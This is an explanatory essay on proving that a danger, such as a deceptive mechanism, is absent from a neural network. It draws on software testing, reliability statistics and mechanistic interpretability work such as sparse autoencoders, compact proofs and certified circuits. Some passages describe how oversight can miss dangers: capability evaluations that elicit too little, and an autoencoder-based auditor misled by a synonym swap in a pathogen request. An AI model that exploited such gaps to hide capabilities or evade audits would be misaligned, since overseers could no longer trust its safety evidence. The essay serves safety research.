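# Proving a danger absent from a neural network: lessons from software testing, medical screening and hazard analysis

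## What does it mean to show that something is absent from a neural network?

A claim of absence is a statement that a system does not contain a given fault, disease, hazard or mechanism. Examples are "this program never loses data" and "this patient does not have cancer". Such claims are harder to support than claims of presence, which a single example can prove, because they require an argument about every place the thing could be, and usually nobody has looked in all of them.

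Three older fields have long faced this problem. Software testers run a program on a chosen sample of inputs and compare the results with the correct outputs, but other inputs remain untested. The tests doctors use to screen people without symptoms miss some of the sick, and doctors have ways to measure how many. In hazard analysis, safety engineers list the ways a chemical plant or aircraft could cause harm before it goes into service, but they can list only the ones they think of.

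Neural networks, the systems behind modern AI, raise this problem in a new form because nobody wrote their abilities into them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers design the training process but, in almost all cases, do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Anyone can test a network by giving it inputs and reading its outputs, but it may behave differently on an input that nobody tried. Mechanistic interpretability, research that explains a network's behaviour by its internal computations, seems to offer a way to address this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists verifying the absence of a capability among the tasks for which researchers most need to look inside, since tests of behaviour can only confirm that a capability is present. It also cautions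 that explanations of internal mechanisms are often incomplete. Researchers usually have only partial mechanistic coverage, meaning that they have explained some of a network's internal computation but not the rest.

### What a network computes

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. In a simplified form that leaves out some rescaling, layer $\ell$ computes

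$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is what the layer receives, the attention module (Attn) brings in information from other tokens, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector separately. The symbol $h'_\ell$ stands for the vector after the attention module has made its addition. After the last layer the network converts the result into probabilities for the next token. The running total is the residual stream. The numbers that it and the other parts of the network hold for a particular input make up the network's activity, which changes with every input. The weights, which determine what each layer adds, stay fixed once training is over.

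These numbers have no labels. A neuron, a single unit in a layer, often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers mostly study features instead. A feature is a direction or pattern in a network's internal activity that represents something recognisable, such as a city or a mistake in computer code. A direction here is a fixed set of proportions across all the numbers in a vector. The more of that mixture the activity contains, the more strongly the feature is present.

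The leading explanation for why single neurons often respond to several unrelated features is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space with a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A network can use these extra directions if it tolerates a little interference between features. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), an article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website for interpretability research. They trained a tiny network with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 inputs, a task that takes two neurons per input if each input has its own neurons. When most inputs were zero most of the time, the network represented more features than it had neurons. This works because features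 that seldom occur together seldom interfere. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis.

### How a sparse autoencoder makes a list, and what it leaves out

If features overlap in this way, nobody can read them off neuron by neuron. The most common tool for pulling them apart is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activity as a few active features drawn from a long learned list, the dictionary. For an activity vector $x$ it produces the approximation

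$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of entry $i$ in the dictionary, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that entry is active (zero or more), and $b$ is a constant. With directions of length one, training minimises the average of

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x).$$

The squared distance penalises a poor copy, the sum penalises using many entries, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight.

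*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known early application of such dictionaries to a commercial model. The researchers trained three, the largest with about 34 million entries, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released that March. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on any one token. Training gives each entry a direction but no name, so researchers work out what it stands for by reading the passages that activate it most, proposing a description, and then forcing the entry up or down to see whether the model's output changes accordingly. One entry responded to both mentions and photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the autoencoder had been trained only on activity from text.

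The dictionary never reproduces a model's activity exactly, and the part it misses, $x - \hat{x}$, is called the reconstruction error. Some of this error follows directly from the training rule. In an idealised case with a single entry, whose true strength in the activity is $a$, the autoencoder picks the strength $f$ that minimises $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$. This gives $f = a - \lambda/2$ when $a$ is larger than $\lambda/2$, and zero otherwise. A feature weaker than $\lambda/2$ therefore ends up entirely in the error, and the autoencoder understates every stronger one. Some later variants avoid the understatement. One popular design drops the penalty $\lambda f$ and keeps only the $k$ strongest entries, with $k$ commonly between 32 and 150 according to Barez and colleagues, but it still discards all the weaker entries.

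The Sonnet dictionaries did not capture up to about a third of the variation in activity. The training rule gives no reason to think this remainder is harmless, because the rule weighs activity by its size, regardless of what the activity does.

### Enumerative safety

Enumerative safety is the hope of listing all of a model's features and showing that none is dangerous. The idea goes back to the same article on superposition, in which Elhage and colleagues wanted a "universal quantifier" over the basic units of a network's computation, so that they could make statements beginning "for every feature". Researchers could then say that certain mechanisms do not exist, and might even catch dangers that nobody had thought to look for. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes a similar ambition to specify a network's computation completely, perhaps as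 explicitly as a computer program.

*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) explains why ordinary machine learning could not show that something is absent from a model. A claim such as "a model will never lie" concerns the worst case across all possible inputs, whereas machine learning is normally concerned with average performance over a given range of inputs. A complete set of features would provide a list to check, item by item, that in some sense covers all of the model's behaviour. Olah called this idea vague and highly speculative.

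If researchers check every feature on a list and find each one harmless, they can conclude that every feature in the network is harmless only if the list is complete. The lists made so far are incomplete. For instance, Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing, so a rare danger could also be missing from the list.

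A missing entry does not even show that the dictionary has left the concept out. Templeton and colleagues note that a model can combine several features to refer to one thing. For example, an entry for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together pick out New York City, but a search for a single "New York City" entry would find nothing. One entry can also cover more than one concept. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that no training rule based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data. A harmful feature could therefore share an entry with a harmless one, and the entry could be named after the harmless one.

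Reconstructing a network's activity accurately also isn't enough to determine which features were active. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, two autoencoders can meet the same bound on reconstruction error and the same limit on the number of active entries, but have different active entries for the same input.

Even a perfect list of features would leave a further difficulty, according to Elhage and colleagues. A model that represents the world well will represent lying, because people lie. Any capable model therefore probably has a deception feature, and the absence of one is the wrong goal anyway. They suggested a subtler claim, that the features for deceptive behaviour take no part in certain circuits, which are sets of connected components that together carry out some computation. Showing this would require a complete account of the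 connections as well as the features.

### Four ways to miss a case

A search that finds nothing may have missed something for four quite different reasons, which call for different remedies.

Sometimes a search misses something because nobody looked where it was. The tests of a payroll program may never run the lines that deal with 29 February, and a doctor may end a colonoscopy before reaching the tumour. The Sonnet dictionaries covered only the middle layer, so the search would have missed a feature confined to an early or late layer. This problem is the easiest of the four to fix, because the searchers can usually identify the places they haven't examined and then examine them.

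A search can also reach the right place and fail to detect what is there. If a program doubles a number when it should square it, a tester who tries 2 runs the faulty line and still gets the right answer, 4. A mammogram can likewise cover the area containing a tumour and miss it because dense tissue hides it. In sparse autoencoders, the corresponding fault is feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire on some inputs because a more specific feature has absorbed its direction. Someone watching the general feature would see no activation on those inputs. Searching more places does not help here. The searchers need to know how often the method misses something that is present.

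A search can also miss a danger that nobody thought to look for. Testers may confirm that a login routine accepts the right password and rejects wrong ones without timing it, although an attacker can work out from the delay before each rejection how many characters were correct. A laboratory can test blood for every virus on its panel and clear a patient who carries one that nobody has yet described. Neural networks are prone to this because they need not solve problems as people do. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small transformer that learned modular addition (adding and keeping the remainder, as on a clock face) using a Fourier transform, a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect. If the researchers had listed the plausible methods beforehand and looked for each, they might well have missed the real one. Sparse autoencoders reduce the problem because they start without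 a list of concepts. But a person or another model must still recognise what each entry in the resulting dictionary means, and some of a network's concepts may have no name in any human language.

Finally, the method may be unable to express the case at all. A type checker, which confirms that a program uses numbers as numbers and text as text, ordinarily cannot represent that a number is in feet when it should be in metres. Even a good X-ray film cannot show an abnormal heart rhythm. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes an equivalent limit for sparse autoencoders, which can rebuild activity only as a sum of a few directions in non-negative amounts. There is evidence that networks store some concepts in other shapes, such as positions along a curve, and no single direction matches a curve. A larger dictionary only supplies more directions, so a different method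 is needed.

### Three strengths of claim

Researchers who have found nothing can make one of three claims, which differ in strength. The strongest is that the network contains no mechanism of the given kind. One counterexample would refute it, and to establish it researchers would have to rule out all four ways a case can be missed.

A more modest claim is that any such mechanism is rare or weak. This allows for missed cases but has to put a limit on them, for example that the mechanism acts in fewer than one conversation in ten thousand, or that it shifts the model's answers by less than some stated amount. Researchers have to support the limit with facts about their search, such as how many cases they examined and how often their method misses a real case. They also have to state the setting in which the limit applies, because behaviour that is rare among ordinary users may be common among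 people trying to provoke it.

The weakest claim of absence is that a particular method did not find the mechanism. This claim describes only the search, so it can be true even if the network contains many copies of the mechanism.

In practice, people often claim that something is absent when their evidence shows only that they did not find it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plans for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. One type, "inability", claims that the system does not possess the capability to cause harm. The evidence comes from dangerous capability evaluations, in which developers try to get a high score out of the model on sets of tasks. A low score shows only that these attempts did not succeed. The paper notes that a malicious outsider may put much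 more effort into misusing a model than its developers did when they tried to misuse it themselves. Concluding from low scores that the model lacks the capability requires assuming that the tests would have brought it out if it were there, and the low scores are no evidence for that assumption.

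## What did Dijkstra's remark about testing rule out, and what did it leave open?

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that program testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...". In *Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970), this is a corollary to an argument about machines whose insides nobody has examined, and the argument comes with a remedy. People tend to quote the sentence without that context, as a slogan against testing.

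### The multiplier

Dijkstra's example was a computer at his university whose documentation listed a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. There are $2^{54}$ possible pairs of such integers, about 18 quadrillion. One multiplication took some tens of microseconds. At 20 microseconds each, trying every pair would take about 11,400 years. Dijkstra estimated more than 10,000.

In its whole working life the multiplier would carry out almost none of these multiplications, so it might seem enough for it to get those few right. Dijkstra's answer was that nobody knows in advance which few they will be, so users need all of them to be right. (Someone who does know how often each input will come up can use tests to support a statistical claim, which is weaker than correctness.)

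A tester who treats the multiplier as a black box, looking only at its inputs and outputs, can try only a negligible fraction of the possible input pairs. That sample may miss whole classes of what Dijkstra called "critical" multiplications. A wiring fault that spoiled one pair in a trillion would still give about 18,000 wrong products, and a million random tests would have a one-in-a-million chance of hitting any of them.

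The argument still holds with faster computers. At a billion multiplications a second, testing the 27-bit circuit in full would take about seven months. But today's processors commonly multiply 64-bit integers, which have $2^{128}$ pairs, and testing all of them at the same speed would take around $10^{22}$ years.

Dijkstra concluded that the only hope lay in no longer treating the mechanism as a black box and taking its structure into account. Size made this more pressing. If a program has $N$ components and each is correct with probability $p$, the chance that the whole program is correct is something like

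$$P = p^N.$$

With 1,000 components that are each 99.9% likely to be correct, $P$ is about 0.37. To be 99% sure of the whole program, a programmer would need each component to be about 99.999% likely to be correct.

### What a test does settle

Dijkstra's remark is too strong if taken literally. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, a newsletter essay, lists the exceptions. When a program has few possible inputs, testers can try them all. There are only 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers, and Dijkstra's machine could have multiplied them all in a second or two. A passing test also shows that the program works for the input tested, provided the program always gives the same output for the same input. If a calendar function passes on every date within 10,000 years of today, it works for all the dates that people care about.

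Tests can also complete a proof. Suppose a ticket program charges one fare to passengers under 16 and another to everyone else. If the program's text shows that it does nothing with a passenger's age except compare it with 16, one test under 16 and one at 16 or over are enough to check every age. A tester who sees only the outputs might guess that ages fall into these two groups, but could not rule out code that treats 47 differently. In *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* (Dijkstra, 1970), Dijkstra described using a program's structure in this way, studying it until one can argue that if certain cases work, all the others must work too. He thought that such reasoning could eventually reduce the number of necessary tests to zero.

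### What a proof needs

A proof of correctness shows only that a program conforms to its specification, an exact statement of what the program should do. The specification can itself be wrong. The newsletter essay gives the example of a function that returns the item just before $x$ in a list, or the last item if $x$ comes first. Its author specified that whenever the function returns a value equal to the last item, $x$ must come first. But for the list $a, r, x, r$, the function correctly returns $r$, which is also the last item, even though $x$ comes third. The author noticed the mistake only while checking the essay.

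A proof also needs a program whose structure keeps the reasoning short. Dijkstra illustrated this in *Structured programming* (1969) with a program made of $N$ successive choices of the form "if this, do A, otherwise do B". Such a program has $2^N$ routes, and following each one takes $N$ steps of reasoning, for a total of $N \cdot 2^N$. Showing instead that both branches of each choice achieve the same stated effect takes $2N$ steps, and combining the $N$ effects takes another $N$, for a total of $3N$. With 20 choices, the first method takes about 21 million steps and the second takes 60.

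The saving depends on each choice having an effect that someone can state briefly, and many programs are not written that way. Dijkstra therefore asked which structures allow proofs without undue labour, and how to write programs that have them, rather than how to prove an arbitrary program correct. For several difficult tasks, he worked out what a proof would require and derived the program from that. He warned that programmers who leave the proof until the program is finished can expect "severe troubles". He also admitted that he had tried his method only on fairly small programs and had no experimental evidence that it would work for large ones.

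### Why a trained network is a hard case

Testing a language model by its outputs has the same problem as testing the multiplier, because there are too many inputs to try. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ prompts of only ten tokens. Dijkstra's argument is therefore a good reason to look inside networks. But he wanted to look inside in order to argue about every input, and an inventory of the parts that researchers have understood does not support such an argument. His $p^N$ also applies to the inventory. If researchers labelled the 34 million entries of the largest Sonnet dictionary and were right about each with probability 0.999, they should expect about 34,000 wrong labels.

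Specifying what to prove is also a problem. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) argues that if people could formalise correctness for a task, they probably would not need a neural network to do it. Narrower properties are easier to state, for example that a network ignores an applicant's sensitive features when it assigns credit. Dijkstra similarly allowed that some broad characteristics may be known exactly even when the requirements are incomplete. "The model contains no deceptive mechanism" is not yet an exact requirement, and a proof could not begin until someone had made it one.

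Trained networks are also not built to be provable. Training adjusts the weights to reduce error, with no pressure towards parts that have short descriptions. The transformer architecture itself does not prevent proof. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2024) specifies a transformer by construction instead of training it, and proves that it follows a standard procedure for deciding whether a logical formula can be true, on every input of a given format. The proof was possible because the network was designed around that procedure.

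### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to prove how well networks trained in the ordinary way perform. They gave small transformers four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and trained them to output the largest. There are $64^4$ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, which is few enough that the researchers could run each network on all of them and check any proof against the network's actual performance. They trained 151 networks from different random starting points, and these were right on 99.92% of inputs on average.

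Each network had a single attention head and no MLP. The researchers studied the weights and found that the head gives larger numbers far more attention and then copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention on it by about 3.4.

They then turned this account into proofs. Each proof has a computation $C$ that takes a network's weights and returns a number, together with a mathematical argument that

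$$C(M) \le \text{accuracy}(M)$$

for every network $M$ of this design. A proof is compact if the computation is short. The crudest version runs the network on everything. A shorter version rests on a theorem that the network must be right about a sequence if it is right about certain related sequences containing at most three different numbers. The researchers made still shorter versions by treating the smaller numbers in a group alike, assuming the worst case for the group, and bounding parts of the network separately. Averaged over the 151 networks, Gross and colleagues obtained these results:

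| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | about $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also group small numbers and bound parts separately | about $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same without one refinement | about $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The networks are the same in every row. The guarantee falls because the researchers replace whatever their account leaves out with worst-case values. For example, suppose an output is the sum of two parts, $y$ and $-y$, where $y$ lies between 0 and 10. The sum is always 0, but someone who bounds the parts separately must take the lowest value of each, 0 and $-10$, and can guarantee only that the sum is at least $-10$. The refinement in the table recovers some of this loss by moving the portion of one part that depends on the shared quantity into the other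 part before taking the minimum.

These losses can compound. Several matrices multiplied together determine the head's attention, and each is a very simple matrix plus a small remainder. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the remainders combined in the worst way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation of why such errors stay small. The reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder is the same kind of remainder, and a proof from the Sonnet dictionaries would have to assume that it takes its most harmful possible value.

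Even a good bound on accuracy doesn't prove that a fault is absent. A guarantee of 95.3% leaves about 790,000 of the 16.8 million sequences unsettled, and these could include the few inputs on which a fault appears. The networks were also far simpler than a language model, and the researchers said that the proofs had taught them nothing qualitatively new about the networks.

The bounds are useful for judging explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied the method to networks trained to combine two elements of a group, such as two rotations of a square. For one network, a proof based on one interpretation guaranteed 100% accuracy, while a proof based on a rival interpretation guaranteed nothing above 0%. The first proof shows that the network was perfectly accurate, so the second bound was low only because the rival explanation was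 weaker. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation, by how tight a bound it supports and how short the proof is.

Proofs also expose gaps in explanations that seem complete. The transformer that learned to do modular addition using a Fourier transform is one of the best-understood neural networks, but *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes that earlier analysts treated its MLP as a black box.

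### Checking an explanation step by step

Short of a proof, researchers can test whether an explanation matches the network at each stage of its computation. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, proposed axioms for such tests and applied them to a two-layer transformer that solves the logic puzzle 2-SAT. The input is a list of clauses such as "A or not B", and the network must determine whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies them all. It was right on 99.76% of test formulas, which had ten clauses and up to five variables.

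According to their explanation, the first layer parses the formula into clauses. In the second, 34 neurons check the formula against the 32 possible assignments, and the network answers "satisfiable" if any of them is strongly active. The axioms require each step of the explanation to produce the same internal state as the matching step of the network, after translation between vectors and symbols. They also require the final answer to stay the same when steps of the explanation replace the network's steps. The researchers make each comparison twice, once with the steps run together from the start and once with each step alone, because small errors in separate steps can add up. Each axiom allows a failure rate $\epsilon$ on inputs from a stated distribution.

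The explanation of the first layer matched the network's state on every test formula. For the second layer, the researchers compared two descriptions of the 34 neurons. The simpler one predicted the wrong internal state for about 31% of formulas, and the more detailed one for about 18%. But replacing the network's own steps with the simpler description changed the final answer in only about 0.3% of cases, compared with 1.3% for the detailed one. Anyone who compared only the final answers would have preferred the description that predicted the internal state less accurately.

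A match also depends on which states count as the same. When Palumbo and colleagues applied their axioms to the modular addition network, the published explanation matched perfectly when they treated states with the same effect on later steps as equal. When they instead rounded one step's values to a single decimal place, the explanation never matched.

Dijkstra's objection applies to these checks too. The researchers estimate $\epsilon$ from a sample of formulas, with a confidence interval, so the explanation could still fail badly on formulas rare in the sample. They say the axioms are necessary but may not be sufficient.

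### Guarantees since 2025

Newer work has extended formal guarantees to larger networks, mostly by proving less about them. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, search image-recognition networks for circuits that agree with the full network throughout a continuous region around chosen inputs. They join a copy of the circuit to the network, feed both the same input, and use an automatic verifier to bound the difference between their outputs. Circuits chosen by the usual method, which compares outputs on a sample of inputs, stopped agreeing with the network after tiny changes to the input.

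The same paper gives an example of why verifying one circuit does not rule out others. A toy network takes two bits and always outputs the second. One of its six components passes the second bit through. Two others compute the first bit and the exclusive or of both bits, which combine to give the same result. The single component and the pair are each a faithful circuit that cannot be reduced further. A researcher who verifies one can explain the network's output on every input and still miss the other.

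Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined a published claim that two attention heads in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, detect repeated words. They checked whether each head would keep attending most to the same token under every small disturbance of the input vectors. At the smallest disturbance size, one head passed on all 60 prompts but the other passed on only 1. By their calibration, even a disturbance two to four times that size covers only 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest change of an actual token, so a certificate of this kind gives no guarantee about any other sentence.

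Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example in which an auditor reads a sparse autoencoder's features and sees that a request concerns cultivating a pathogen. After a synonym replaces one word, the main features are about workplace culture, and the auditor would let the request through. The researchers computed proven limits on how far an autoencoder can stray from the model's activity under such replacements. Retraining a GPT-2 autoencoder with this in mind cut the limit by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features on an input were guaranteed to stay among the strongest. They attribute this partly to GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-token prediction for 21% of single-synonym replacements. Their verifiers cannot yet track a set of inputs through the whole model, so they prove their limits one layer at a time.

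Some guarantees apply to the research procedure rather than the model. *Certified Circuits* (2026) gives a method for certifying that a circuit search will return the same circuit after limited changes to its dataset. This makes the finding more reliable, but a stable search can still miss something every time.

Researchers had to write a compact proof by hand for each network and task, which limited the method's use. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) shows how, in principle, to construct one from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns a single dictionary across several layers. The same method would then work for any model with a crosscoder. The bound loosens when several features act on the same MLP neuron, and the paper defines a measure of this interaction. Superposition makes such overlaps likely, so these proofs have another form of the remainder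 that weakened the 2024 proofs.

Behaviour that unfolds over a long text is harder to explain. Barez and colleagues observe that most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token, and that summarising a computation spread over many tokens remains difficult. Misleading someone over a whole conversation would be an example of such behaviour.

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, came closest to Dijkstra's own advice. A network the size of GPT-2 had to close a quotation with the right type of mark. Ordinary attempts to find a circuit and then verify it failed, so Somani removed the network's normalisation steps, replaced some attention heads with short programs and adjusted only the weights attached to those programs. A solver then proved that a circuit with three connections gives the right answer on all 1,280 prompts of a fixed list. For a similar task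 with brackets, which calls for the same procedure, Somani found no exact circuit smaller than the full set of 144 attention heads. In earlier trials on a small network, retraining restored the right answers but left the network able to bypass the installed program. Somani concludes that at scale "we must build the object we can verify", but does not claim that the altered network lacks other mechanisms for the same task.

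## How low a failure rate can tests without a failure establish?

Dijkstra wanted to know that a program was right on every input. A tester who settles for less can ask how often the program will fail on its operational profile, the distribution of inputs it meets in real use. Simple arithmetic shows how much a run of tests without a failure helps to answer that question.

### The rule of three

Suppose a program fails on a share $p$ of the inputs in its operational profile, and a tester draws $n$ of these inputs at random. The chance that the program passes every test is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is 1 in 1,000, the program will pass 1,000 tests about 37% of the time, so passing them is poor evidence that the rate is any lower. It will pass 3,000 tests only about 5% of the time. To find the highest rate that a clean run leaves plausible, the tester sets $(1-p)^n$ equal to 0.05 and solves for $p$.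 When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in 1983, a tester who sees no failures in n trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 trials without a failure, that limit is about 1 in 1,000. If the rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, 3,000 trials would pass without a failure at most about 5% of the time.

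Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more trials, because the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, gives a requirement of 4,602 clean demands for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence, a demand being an occasion on which a safety system has to act. Establishing a lower failure rate can take far more trials, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the rate. Getting below 1 in a million at 95% confidence takes three million clean trials.

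The bound assumes that the tester knows the operational profile and draws trials from it, that the trials are independent, that the tester recognises every failure, and that the system in use is the same as the system tested.

Even modest failure rates have been hard to establish in practice. Bishop and colleagues recount the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. Its software protection system was supposed to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler backup system could support a stronger reliability claim. Regulators accepted the less strict figure based on the development process and an analysis of the code. Statistical tests supported it only after the reactor had its licence.

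### A million years of testing

Aircraft software has to meet far stricter targets. In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may fail with a probability of only $10^{-9}$ on a 10-hour flight. If the software receives $K$ inputs an hour and fails on each with probability $p$, the chance of at least one failure in $t$ hours is

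$$1-(1-p)^{Kt} \approx 1 - e^{-Ktp}.$$

To meet the target, the software must run for an average of $10^{10}$ hours between failures. Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would have to wait, on average, to see one failure:

| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

By the rule of three, supporting the target at 95% confidence would require a failure-free run about three times as long. Butler and Finelli thought that budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

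Finding and fixing bugs during testing doesn't make it practical to establish very low failure rates. In one experiment, a program's failure rate per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. According to a later reanalysis, if the rate kept falling at this pace, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs before a program receiving ten inputs a second met the aircraft target, and the last bug would take about 340,000 years to appear.

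Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They explained that faults that cause frequent failures show up first and programmers remove them, which leaves the faults that rarely cause failures. They cited data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only way they saw to rule this out was another long run without failures.

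### From one clean run to the next

Littlewood and Strigini also asked how long a program that has run cleanly for $t_0$ hours will go on doing so. They used Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a prior (a set of beliefs held before the test) and updates it on the evidence. Suppose failures arrive at an unknown rate $\lambda$ per hour, and the observer begins by treating every value of $\lambda$ as equally plausible. After $t_0$ clean hours, the observer's belief about $\lambda$ has density $t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}$. The chance of another $t$ clean hours is then

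$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

If $t$ equals $t_0$, this probability is one half. One year without a failure therefore gives even odds of a second year without one. To be 95% sure that the next year will be free of failures, the observer would need to have already seen 19 such years.

They admitted that nobody starts from such complete ignorance. But a more informed prior helps only if the observer is already close to the conclusion before testing. Suppose an observer wants to give a program even odds of lasting a million hours after watching it run for a thousand without failure. In one of their examples, the observer would have had to put the probability at 46% before the test began.

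Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that faster and cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so other doubts mattered more, such as whether the testing equipment was sound and whether the oracle, which decides if an output is correct, could be trusted. They also corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed limit on what testing can establish, often 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They said the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence testers can feasibly collect.

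### Arguing that there are no faults

Littlewood and Strigini also argued in 2011 that because good development practice aims to prevent or remove faults, following it is evidence that software has no faults, rather than evidence for a particular failure rate. A program without faults will never fail, so this suggests an alternative to the statistical bound.

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) show in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* that if a program is fault-free with probability $P$, its chance of surviving any period of use is at least $P$, however long the period and whatever the mix of inputs within the range it was built for. They consider a system that will face 10,000 demands in its lifetime. For a 90% chance of no failure, its failure rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 demands. Establishing that rate with 95% confidence takes some 300,000 tests without a failure.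 A 90% probability that the software is fault-free would also give at least a 90% chance of no failure.

On its own, though, this could leave a 10% chance of software that fails often, so they combined it with testing. Suppose that the program, if it is faulty, fails on each demand with probability $q$. After $n$ clean demands, the chance that the next $m$ are also clean is

$$\frac{P+(1-P)(1-q)^{n+m}}{P+(1-P)(1-q)^{n}}.$$

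The value of $q$ is unknown, but Strigini and Povyakalo proved that some single value minimises the probability that the next $m$ demands are free of failures, and that no probability distribution over $q$ gives a lower result. If $q$ is large, the $n$ tests would almost certainly have exposed the fault. If it is tiny, the next $m$ demands will probably be free of failures anyway. The worst case lies in between. With $P$ at 0.5 and $m$ equal to $n$, the minimum probability is about 83%, compared with 50% for an observer who starts from ignorance. With $P$ at 0.9 it is about 97%. As $m$ grows relative to $n$, the minimum falls towards $P$.

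Bishop and colleagues show how quickly a few tests can remove the worst possibilities. An expert who is 99% confident that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 2,000 demands must, to be safe, plan for a failure rate of about 1 in 95, because in the remaining 1% of cases the system might fail every time. After only 50 demands without a failure, that rate drops to about 1 in 1,700. More failure-free demands can never bring it below 1 in 2,000 unless the expert also thinks the system might have no faults. In that case, enough of them will make the expert nearly certain that it has none.

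$P$ is hard to justify. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest basing it on a record of similar products from the same process that turned out to be fault-free, or on a known rate at which the checks catch faults. They concede that nobody can be certain the past products had no faults.

The argument has an additional problem for language models. A model normally picks each token at random according to the probabilities it computes, which are all above zero. Unless developers cut off the unlikely tokens, every harmful text has some chance of appearing, so $P$ is zero for the claim that the model never produces one. The argument fits claims about mechanisms better, since a network can lack a mechanism entirely. Partial mechanistic coverage might then justify a higher $P$, but interpretability researchers can't say how much higher, because they have no record of networks known to be free of a mechanism.

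### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Copies of a language model are much cheaper to run than copies of a flight computer. Three billion test answers without a failure would put the failure rate below 1 in a billion, and people already send language models billions of queries a day. But use grows along with testing capacity. A model that fails once in a million answers will fail once a day, on average, if it gets a million queries a day. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a developer who knows nothing about the failure rate beforehand would need 19 months' worth of test traffic without a failure to be 95% sure of one month of use without a failure.

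Testing one answer per request can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse such requests. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of them.

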